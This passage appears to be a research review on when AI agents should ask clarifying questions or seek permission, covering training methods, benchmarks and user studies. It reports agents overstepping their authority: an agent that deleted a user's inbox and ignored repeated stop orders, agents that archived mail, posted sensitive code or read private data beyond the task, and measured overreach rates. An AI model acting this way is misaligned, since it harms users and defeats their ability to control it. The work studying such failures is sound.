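The two conversations in a pair are the same length and differ in one exchange, so the model can't tell them apart by counting questions. Ordinary training on unpaired conversations produced a model that roughly did count questions, becoming more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said.

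In tests on 261 conversations about new cases, CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than always stopping after a fixed number of questions, set to match CaRT's average. The original model and the one with ordinary training did about as well as stopping after a fixed number. Liu and colleagues also built 51 new pairs and asked each model whether to stop or continue. The original model was right 57% of the time. Training on pairs without explanations raised this to 85%, but the full method, with explanations, reached only 66%.

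Liu and colleagues argue that explanations still help, because a new classifier trained on the full method's internal states was right 77% of the time, compared with 65% without explanations. That comparison used only about 30 test conversations, and the margins of error overlap widely. The evidence for the pairs is much stronger. The researchers also removed conversations in which the success rate never reached 10%, so the test can't show whether the model would detect that further questions wouldn't help.

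### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

CaRT leaves the choice of question to another model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide both whether to ask and what to ask. This *clarifier* monitors an agent and can ask the user a question after the agent uses a tool.

During training, the program knows the user's full goal, though the agent doesn't. It measures how probable the clarifier finds the text of that goal, with and without the question and the user's answer:

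reward = average log-probability of the goal after the exchange − average log-probability before it

Not asking earns a reward of zero. A useful question earns a positive reward, and a question that only adds distracting text can earn a negative one. Because the reward measures only information about the user's goal, it is less likely than a reward for general information gain to encourage questions that don't affect the action. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the "after" figure, results were worse with the clarifier than without one.

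They tested the method on τ-bench, in which agents use tools to handle requests from simulated customers. Across five agents, the average success rate was 23.6% without a clarifier, 23.0% with a larger untrained one and 27.3% with the trained one. The trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, less than half as many as the untrained one, and added 0.3 steps overall. These averages give the 50 airline tasks the same weight as the 115 retail tasks. If every task counts equally, the trained clarifier raises the success rate by about 2.6 points instead of 3.7.

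Missing information was also only a minor cause of failure for at least one agent. Qwen3 8B succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and only 18% when it received the user's full intent at the start. The clarifier therefore made up nearly all of the difference, but the agent still failed more than four tasks in five.

The timing of the questions is a more serious limitation. Asking the user a question after the first tool call works well if that call only looks something up, such as which meetings are on Thursday, but it is too late if the call has already cancelled a meeting.

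### A range of turns instead of one right moment

Often there is no single correct moment to act. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that listen to a professional and a client and prepare actions without being asked. It defines a range of turns at which each action is ready. If the range is turns 8 to 14, the assistant can act at any of those turns without making a mistake.

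They measure timing in two ways:

- *Proactive timing* is the share of the assistant's predicted actions that come no later than the end of the range.
- The *fault trigger rate* is the share of actions marked as ready by the assistant that fall outside the range.

An action marked ready at turn 3 would therefore score well on proactive timing despite being five turns early, and only the fault trigger rate would count against it.

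A language model sets the ranges after reading the whole conversation, including later turns. Ding and colleagues argue that this hindsight is necessary for spotting opportunities, but it could also lead the model to mark an action as ready too soon. If the user writes "Cancel my Thursday meeting" and then "the supplier one", the model might mark the cancellation as ready after the first message. An assistant trained on that label would learn to act before the user had said which meeting to cancel.

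Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on conversations from customer support and, separately, from mortgage consultations. In customer support, their two main versions had proactive timing scores of 0.235 and 0.252, compared with at most 0.227 for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. But the trained versions also had higher fault trigger rates, at 7.1% and 10.9%, compared with at most 6.5% for the other three models. Training made the assistant act earlier, but it also acted too early more often. The assistants only proposed actions, so no client saw the results.

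They also found that the model learned little from a single reward for a whole conversation. These conversations often lasted more than 20 turns, and a score at the end doesn't show which turns led to it. They rewarded each turn separately instead, so the rest of the conversation affected training mainly through the hindsight labels. CollabLLM avoids this problem by simulating only two turns. Someone therefore still has to choose how to convert a conversation's outcome into a score for each decision.

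### What simulated users teach

This kind of training needs thousands of conversations, so CollabLLM, CaRT and Deng and colleagues' clarifier all learned from simulated users. A model may learn those simulated users' habits instead of good timing.

CollabLLM used GPT-4o-mini to play the user in both training and the simulated tests, so some of the gains may come from adapting to that one model. The simulated user was also instructed to make vague or incomplete requests early in the conversation, so a model trained with it will learn that a first message nearly always leaves something out. The study with real people is the best evidence against this objection, because the participants had no such instructions and still preferred the trained model. But they were all writing documents and started with only a rough idea of what they wanted, much like the simulated user.

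Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with a strict simulated user that gives information only when the question is specific and relevant. If the user revealed its goal in response to any question, the clarifier could earn high rewards by asking something generic. The strict user prevents this but is unrealistic in a different way, since plenty of real people would give a helpful answer to "Could you tell me more?"

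All three methods also leave out waiting. Their simulated users speak only after the assistant finishes its turn, and Liu and colleagues instructed their simulated patients to reveal only what they were asked for. A model can't learn from such users that people sometimes supply a missing detail unprompted. The systems from 2020 could learn this, but not whether a question was worth asking.

### Where the price of a question is set

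Training builds the penalty for each question into the reward, where it can be harder to notice and change than in an explicit value-of-information calculation.

CollabLLM's length penalty is 0.0005 per token for code and maths and 0.0001 for documents. A question and answer totalling 40 tokens therefore adds a penalty of 0.02 in a coding task and 0.004 in a writing task, whatever the consequences of guessing wrong. The penalty is capped at 1, so tokens after the first 2,000 in code and maths add nothing to it. Even after training, the maths conversations in the test averaged about 2,400 tokens, so some late questions may have added no penalty. The engagement mark may also have rewarded the model for asking, since the judge's instructions in the simulated tests reserved the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

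CaRT discourages extra questions with a threshold. One version, trained with reinforcement learning, rewarded the model for stopping once the success rate reached 50%. By comparison, the irreversible Thursday cancellation required 93% confidence, even though a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than a cancelled meeting. Deng and colleagues' reward has no penalty for taking up the user's time. They say a practical system should weigh the benefit of a question against the burden on the user, but leave that to another part of the system.

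Even an explicit penalty can have effects that a designer could not predict from its weights alone. Ding and colleagues tried a reward in which the penalty for faults had a weight of 0 in the first third of training, 0.1 in the second and 0.4 in the last. The fault trigger rate more than tripled in customer support, to 11.4%, but fell by about three-quarters in the mortgage consultations, to 0.4%.

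Ding and colleagues found that one setting, the weight given to a language model's judgement of the assistant's timing, worked as a "speed-control knob". At higher settings, the assistant learned more quickly to act early, but its fault trigger rate also rose more quickly. Anyone who wants a different balance has to train the model again, whereas a designer with an explicit formula can change the penalty at any time. Some models, like GPT-4.1 in Dong and colleagues' tests, barely respond to such changes.

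### Timing in a new domain

CollabLLM's tendency to ask for clarification carried over to new material better than its ability to recognize when asking was unnecessary. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding with questions about passages of text, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

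Whether that is an improvement depends on how often real requests are ambiguous. If a needless question is as bad as a missed one, the trained model makes better decisions overall than the original, which tends to just answer, only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous. A missed question often does more harm than a needless one, which would lower that threshold, but the model can't adjust to the share of ambiguous requests or to the relative harm of the two mistakes.

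CaRT's advantage shrank on skin conditions, which were not part of its training. It still did better than the original model and the one with ordinary training, both of which did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions. Learning from matched pairs seems to have taught it something about when information is sufficient that applies beyond the original cases.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier only on retail tasks, yet across the five agents it raised success on airline tasks from 24.5 to 29.9%, a larger gain than in retail. With only 50 airline tasks, that is fewer than three extra successes per agent, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The choice of reward can also make a large difference to transfer. On Qwen3 8B, one clarifier was trained on information gain and another was rewarded for questions that a language model rated highly. Both scored 18.3% in retail, so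 testing there alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either. On airline tasks, the clarifier trained on the language model's ratings scored 8.0%, against 17.3% for information gain and 14.3% with no clarifier.

Ding and colleagues trained models separately for each domain, so they didn't test whether training in one domain helps in another. On their combined ranking of timing and accuracy, the trained models came first and second in customer support. In the mortgage consultations, the better one came fourth, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4, none of which had been trained on the task. A company entering a new domain might therefore do as well by giving an existing model good instructions as by collecting conversations to train its own.

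## Ask permission before consequential actions

On the fifth view, an assistant should take some actions only after the user has agreed to them, however certain it is that the user would agree. This applies even to an assistant whose training on many conversations has made it very good at predicting what users want.

### A correct guess that still oversteps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a user called Emily who asks an agent to go through her work inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. Emily checks and finds that the threads were unimportant and the emails were promotions, so she would probably have accepted every suggestion. But she had asked for suggestions, and the agent made the decisions itself.

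Zhang and colleagues use the law of agency to explain what went wrong. In an agency relationship, one person (the *principal*) agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control. An agent that goes beyond what the principal authorised breaks that agreement, whether or not any harm follows. This also creates practical problems for Emily, who can no longer assume that it is safe to ask the agent for advice and may have to answer to her employer for what it does in her name.

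Someone who prefers to calculate the value of a question could include the harm of overstepping in the calculation. In the Thursday example, cancelling the right meeting was worth 10 and asking first was worth 8. If the harm to the user of acting without permission is greater than 2, asking is better even when the assistant is 100% sure. The expected harm from a wrong guess shrinks as confidence rises, but the harm of overstepping stays the same. The two views can therefore agree on what to do if the designer includes this harm, but neither Dong and colleagues' method nor REVOIR includes it.

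Under the permission view, an assistant needn't ask before every step. A user who types "Cancel the supplier call" has already permitted the cancellation. But ordinary language often leaves the limits of a request vague. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test tasks, a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of their shows to a booking agent, and the AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. A human annotator thought this exceeded the request, but the language model used to judge the same run classified it as within the request.

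### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, gave OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, almost the same task as Emily's. In posts transcribed by Willison (2026), Yue says she told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows that between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing, told it "Do not do that", and twice ordered it to stop, but it kept running commands to clear out old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted her entire inbox, though Yue doesn't say in her posts how many emails she lost.

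The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, and that this removed her instruction. In compaction, the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for new material. This explains the first deletions, but not why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. When she confronted it afterwards, it replied "I violated it. You're right to be upset" and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That promise was also text in a conversation, so another compaction could remove it.

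Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily enforce a boundary. Conventional software could have enforced this one. For instance, a mail program could let the agent read messages but block deletions until the user pressed a button. Compaction might then have changed what the agent proposed, but Yue would still have had her emails.

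### How often agents exceed their authority

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench, a set of test tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They describe each task with an *authorization contract*, which has three parts:

- The *instruction* is the user's request in ordinary language.
- The *completion criteria* state what counts as finishing the task.
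- The *out-of-authorization actions* are specific things the user did not permit.

In one task, the user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent is allowed to read the forum but not to post from the user's account. In one run, it found the right fix but exceeded its authority by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The pressure might come from a vague instruction, an old instruction that still seems to apply, or a malicious message planted in a file. The agent can always finish the task without overstepping, but the test environment does not block the forbidden action. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort in three *harnesses* (the software that gives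 a model its tools and runs it step by step). Each combination of model, effort and harness attempted every task once, which produced 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 trajectories.

A trajectory counted as out of authorisation if the agent took any of the listed forbidden actions, whether or not it caused harm or finished the task. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the trajectories and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 sampled. Overall, 19.2% of trajectories, or about 1,320, were out of authorisation. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in another. It was 19.1% among completed runs, so agents that finished the task were no more likely to have stayed within their authority.

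Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That is too strong, because every task in the study put the agent under some pressure to overstep, and most everyday requests probably don't. On the other hand, the count leaves out any unauthorised action that wasn't on the study's list.

Agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). Designers also can't count on agents to hold back just because an action is serious. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Protection against attackers wouldn't be enough either, because in another set of matched pairs, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious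 messages did (17.6%).

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, and the association held after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to notice. The simulated user also had instructions to refuse every forbidden action an agent proposed, and real users are less consistent. When agents asked and still overstepped, perhaps they had asked about something else.

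### Drift over several steps

An agent can also exceed its authority gradually. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, describe an agent that has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. To improve the draft, it looks up private customer history and then searches a manager's mailbox. They call this *authorization drift*, meaning that the agent expands what it allows itself to do in pursuit of the user's goal, without any attacker directing it. They distinguish four types, illustrated here with a request to cancel the supplier call:

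- In *data drift*, the agent reads information beyond what the task permits, such as the user's private messages about the supplier.
- In *tool drift*, it uses a tool it has no permission to use, such as the company's payment system.
- In *scope drift*, it expands the objective, perhaps by cancelling the supplier's contract as well.
- In *time drift*, it carries on after the task should have ended, for example by watching the calendar and cancelling next week's call too.

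Data drift was the most common type and tended to happen 20 to 50% of the way through a task. Scope and time drift were most common at 60 to 80%, and tool drift peaked after 70%. Asking permission before the agent sends or deletes something therefore comes too late to prevent most data drift, because the agent has already read the mailbox, which can't be undone. This complicates OpenAI's advice that a model should look for missing details before asking the user. The Thursday request plainly permits the assistant to open the calendar, but much less clearly permits it to search private messages for hints about which meeting the user meant.

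The study covered 648 tasks and 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks but drifted in 57% of runs, and the Qwen models drifted in 43% to 61%. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of tasks, so it may have stayed within bounds mainly by doing very little. A harness that separated planning from execution reduced one Qwen model's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. Agents didn't usually need to drift, since at least one run succeeded without it for 86% of the tasks analysed.

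Cao and colleagues designed these tasks as a stress test, with tempting shortcuts for the agents. They generally accepted a task only if agents had drifted in at least two of eight trial runs, so the rates don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use. They also drew many of the boundaries from professional norms instead of explicit instructions like Yue's, which told her agent to wait. Some users might welcome an email draft that took the customer's history into account.

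### What people approve when an agent asks

Asking for permission protects users only if they refuse the actions they don't want. In August 2026 Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants used one of three permission designs:

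- With *per-action approval*, they allowed or denied every action.
- With *automated review*, a language model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant.
- With *standing rules*, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

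| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Approval requests per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead under every design. Standing rules blocked less overreach than per-action approval, and this difference was statistically reliable. They also blocked less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules did not reliably save time compared with per-action approval, although setting them up might have been worthwhile in a longer session.

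In most cases, people allowed the overreach themselves. The automated reviewer had sent all seven of these actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Those who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two kinds of overreach without stopping anything necessary, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known it would have this effect when they set the rule, so "ask" may have seemed sensible.

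Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone who approves a request to buy $12 travel insurance has given permission, and may simply want the insurance. Most people in every group also let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to object to. Yan's blocking rate therefore measures how closely people kept to the original task, which is not quite the same as how well a design protected them. But in the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants may also have spent simulated money more freely than they would their own.

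### Do people read what they approve?

A common objection is that people who receive frequent requests will approve them without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle requests from AI agents. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

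Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users review requests carelessly. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Still, the decline in refusals is consistent with approval fatigue.

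But fatigue can't be the whole problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Sending them fewer requests would not have fixed that. The requests may also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but, if approved, runs whatever code the file contains.

More informative permission requests seem to help people refuse unsafe actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. In their experiment, 80 volunteers each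 judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. People who saw a conventional request approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions, compared with 32.5% for people who also saw the exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. The rate was 24.2% when the request organised the same facts around the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example by stating that the attachment contained raw invoice rows.

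People took longer to judge the better requests (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate actions (85.8% instead of 91.7%). Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the benefit of reorganising it could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also can't show whether people would keep reading after a hundred mostly harmless requests.

If people stop reading permission requests, their approvals also become poor training data. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. An assistant that learned from these approvals could infer that a user is happy for it to delete files when the user has just stopped checking.

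Automated checks reduce the number of requests, but they don't replace the user's permission. Anthropic designed its check mainly to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Archiving Emily's unimportant threads is none of these, so such a check might well allow it. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of all overstepping occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm. Commercial products haven't solved this problem either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

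It may work better to ask for permission less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, but they are evidently considering them. An agent could ask the user to approve a plan, and separate software could hold the agent to it and request permission again only when the agent departs from it. Two-thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, so users might pay more attention to a departure than to a routine command. None of these studies tested this combination of plan approval and enforcement, and the software would still have to recognise departures. For example, it would have to determine whether permission to send a list of show dates also covers the venues.

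## When an answer comes too late to help

A plan the user approved in advance can still have a gap that nobody noticed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building the wrong table for a quarterly report before it realises the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The agent could have asked at step two, but it is less obvious how much it loses by waiting until step 30.

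Supporters of waiting would settle the meaning of "quarterly" before the agent builds anything. On the value-of-information view, the loss from a late answer depends on how much of the remaining work it can still improve. People who favour acting first expect a late answer to do little harm as long as the agent can rebuild the table. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a research agent that accepts new messages while it works, adds that some questions can't be asked early. It argues that research tasks are "underspecified at the start and better specified by execution", since a source may overturn the original premise, or the user may see from the emerging report that it has the wrong aim. Those who would train a model on outcomes don't need to predict the right moment to ask, because the model should learn it from the outcomes. On the permission view, the agent must ask before it acts,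 in this case before it sends the report, however much work it has done.

### Four kinds of missing information

The answer may depend on what is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish four types:

- A *goal* is what the agent should produce. For example, a user supplies attendance records and salary rates and wants a payroll spreadsheet, but doesn't say what to calculate.
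- A *constraint* is a rule or limit, such as the budget for a "reasonable" flight.
- An *input* is the material to work from, such as which dataset is the "latest" one.
- *Context* is background knowledge, such as who belongs to "the team".

Pu and colleagues started with complete tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (using many software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real code). A language model deleted one or two pieces of information from each task, and agents attempted the incomplete version several times. The researchers called a gap *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if the results varied and *benign* if the agents reliably filled it in. They discarded cases where the deletion had created a different valid task, such as when "find users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". This left 285 incomplete tasks.

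Outcome-critical gaps reduced task completion the most, which is partly true by definition. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete all of the original tasks but only 14% of those with outcome-critical gaps, or 70% when it could ask a simulated user. With benign gaps, it completed 90% without asking.

The most critical type of information varied by benchmark. On MCP-Atlas, the five models succeeded on 31 to 49% of tasks when a goal, constraint or input was missing, and on 75 to 92% when context was missing, though only about a dozen tasks lacked context. Missing goals did the most harm on SWE-Bench Pro, while missing constraints did the least harm on TheAgentCompany.

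How the failure looks also depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks. With complete instructions, agents finished 77% of runs and nearly always followed the rules. Without a goal, they finished only 14%. Without the constraints, they finished 78%, but every finished run broke a rule that the researchers had removed. The test encouraged this to some extent. In one scheduling task, the altered request dropped a ban on opening protected files and also told the agent to use any validation material that looked useful. Still, an agent without a goal tends to get stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, while an agent that doesn't know about a rule can finish without meeting any obstacle.

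### The commitment model

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026, Gulati and colleagues propose a simple model of why answers lose value. As an agent works, more of its steps come to depend on whatever it has assumed about the missing fact:

value of an answer at step t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of steps so far that depend on the missing fact)

Suppose the answer "fiscal quarters" is worth 10 before the agent starts. If four of the agent's first ten steps depended on the choice of quarter, the answer is worth at most 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 after those steps. It may be worth less, because the agent also has to reconcile the answer with what it has already done.

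The model predicts that answers will lose value differently for each type of information. Goals and context affect nearly every later step, so answers about them should lose value quickly. Inputs affect only the steps that use the data, and an agent can often find the data on its own, so answers about inputs should lose value gradually. An agent may not notice a constraint until it breaks it, and learning about the constraint late could disrupt finished work.

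The formula is more useful as an illustration than as a calculation. It assumes that a step based on a wrong guess can't be recovered, although an agent can often redo it. Taken literally, it also implies that if the first step depends on the goal, the share is already 100% and the answer is worthless from then on.

### Supplying the fact at a fixed point

Gulati and colleagues tested these predictions on 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each task three times under seven conditions. It had the complete instructions in one condition and never received the missing fact in another. In the other five, a message supplied the fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the steps the model normally took with complete instructions. The message was worded as an afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result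 in CSV format." The models could not ask questions, so the timing did not depend on whether they noticed the gap.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ran on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 ran only on MCP-Atlas, for a total of 6,048 runs. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. It omits context, which had very few cases, and constraints on TheAgentCompany, where every score was zero.

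| Benchmark and missing fact | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
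| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The clearest result is for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where an answer 10% of the way through a task brought success almost up to the level with complete instructions, and an answer at 70% made no difference. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so 10% means after the first or second step, and the agent needs to ask about the goal almost before it does anything. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but hadn't specified a format, and the models defaulted to JSON, a format meant for programs. By the halfway point, two of the three models had to throw away three to five steps to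 switch to CSV. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

On MCP-Atlas, scores declined more slowly for answers about inputs, from 0.46 at 10% to 0.36 at the halfway point, and Gulati and colleagues conclude that these answers stay useful until then. The evidence for this is thin, because 0.36 is only 0.03 above the score when the fact is never supplied, a difference of roughly one case in 28. The decline also looks slow partly because answers about inputs had less to add. At 30%, an answer about the goal still delivered a quarter of its possible improvement, compared with about an eighth for an answer about an input. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about goals also kept their value better than answers about inputs. The evidence that very early answers help is therefore stronger than the evidence about which type stays useful longest.

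### Is a late answer worse than none?

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that delaying any type of clarification past the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The full results contradict this. Of the 22 scores for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through, including those for context, twelve are higher than the score with no answer, four are the same and six are lower. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight are higher. A goal supplied at 90% raised success from 0.46 to 0.71.

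The lower scores are mostly small differences in small groups. The largest drop, from 0.60 to 0.40 for context on MCP-Atlas, is one case out of five. Inputs on MCP-Atlas fell from 0.33 to 0.25 at 90%, or about two cases. The results on TheAgentCompany are inconclusive because agents usually failed its tasks even with complete instructions. Late answers can cause problems in individual runs. In one budget report, agents that learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands tried to rescale their work and sometimes introduced rounding errors. But the scores don't show that this happens often enough to make staying silent better.

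The SWE-Bench Pro results may also overstate the benefit of late answers. Some of its tasks normally took a single step, so all five answer times were the same moment, and the number of such tasks isn't reported. It is also unclear why the results list 130 cases for TheAgentCompany, since 30 tasks and three models allow only 90 and each case is supposed to count under only one type. The only statistically reliable improvements were for outcome-critical gaps in goals and constraints, and none came from answers given after the 30% point.

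A separate experiment supports the view that late information is usually worth having. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks with an update they needed to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 14% of the tasks without the update, 47% when it came a fifth of the way through, and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 13% without the update, 47% with an early one, and 42% with a late one. The published results for the other four models contain duplicated rows, so they are less reliable.

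A wrong step on a website is often easy to undo, which may explain why late updates worked so well. But agents still had to notice what to undo. In one run, the user asked whether it was quicker to walk or drive to a university, then added that they would be starting from Randyland, a museum. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it compared the wrong routes.

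Even when a late answer allows the agent to complete the task, the agent may have wasted work. Gulati and colleagues counted the steps that agents took before receiving the answer but did not take when they had complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, these made up none of the steps before the answer when it came at the 10% point, and 22% when it came at the 90% point. The share rose from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas, and the average number of such steps rose from 0.7 to 10.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures are upper limits on wasted work because some of the steps were probably useful. For example, an agent that searches a database for the right table learns something about the data.

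### When models choose the moment

In a further 300 sessions on seven TheAgentCompany tasks, the models could decide for themselves when to ask. They were told that the task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

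Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked within the best period for any type of information, but they also estimate that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task, and both averages fall within that period. The models asked about goals later than the recommended 10%, but that figure comes from the short MCP-Atlas tasks. These sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference.

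Asking more often wasn't linked to better results either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, though the models differ in many other ways. In LHAW, a language model reviewed the agents' questions and found problems with timing in at most 4% of the runs that included questions. It found problems with the questions themselves, such as asking about two things at once, in 45 to 97% of those runs. The timing figure may be too low, because a reviewer may not be able to tell from a transcript that an earlier question would have helped the agent succeed.

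### Asking before or during the work

All of these models are now several generations old. The closest newer test is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which used 100 software tasks built from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. It compared agents that had to ask all their questions before writing any code with agents that could switch between asking and coding. A simulated client answered both groups' questions. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

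| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6 | 5 |
| Questions before and during coding | 26 | 13 |
| Questions only before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

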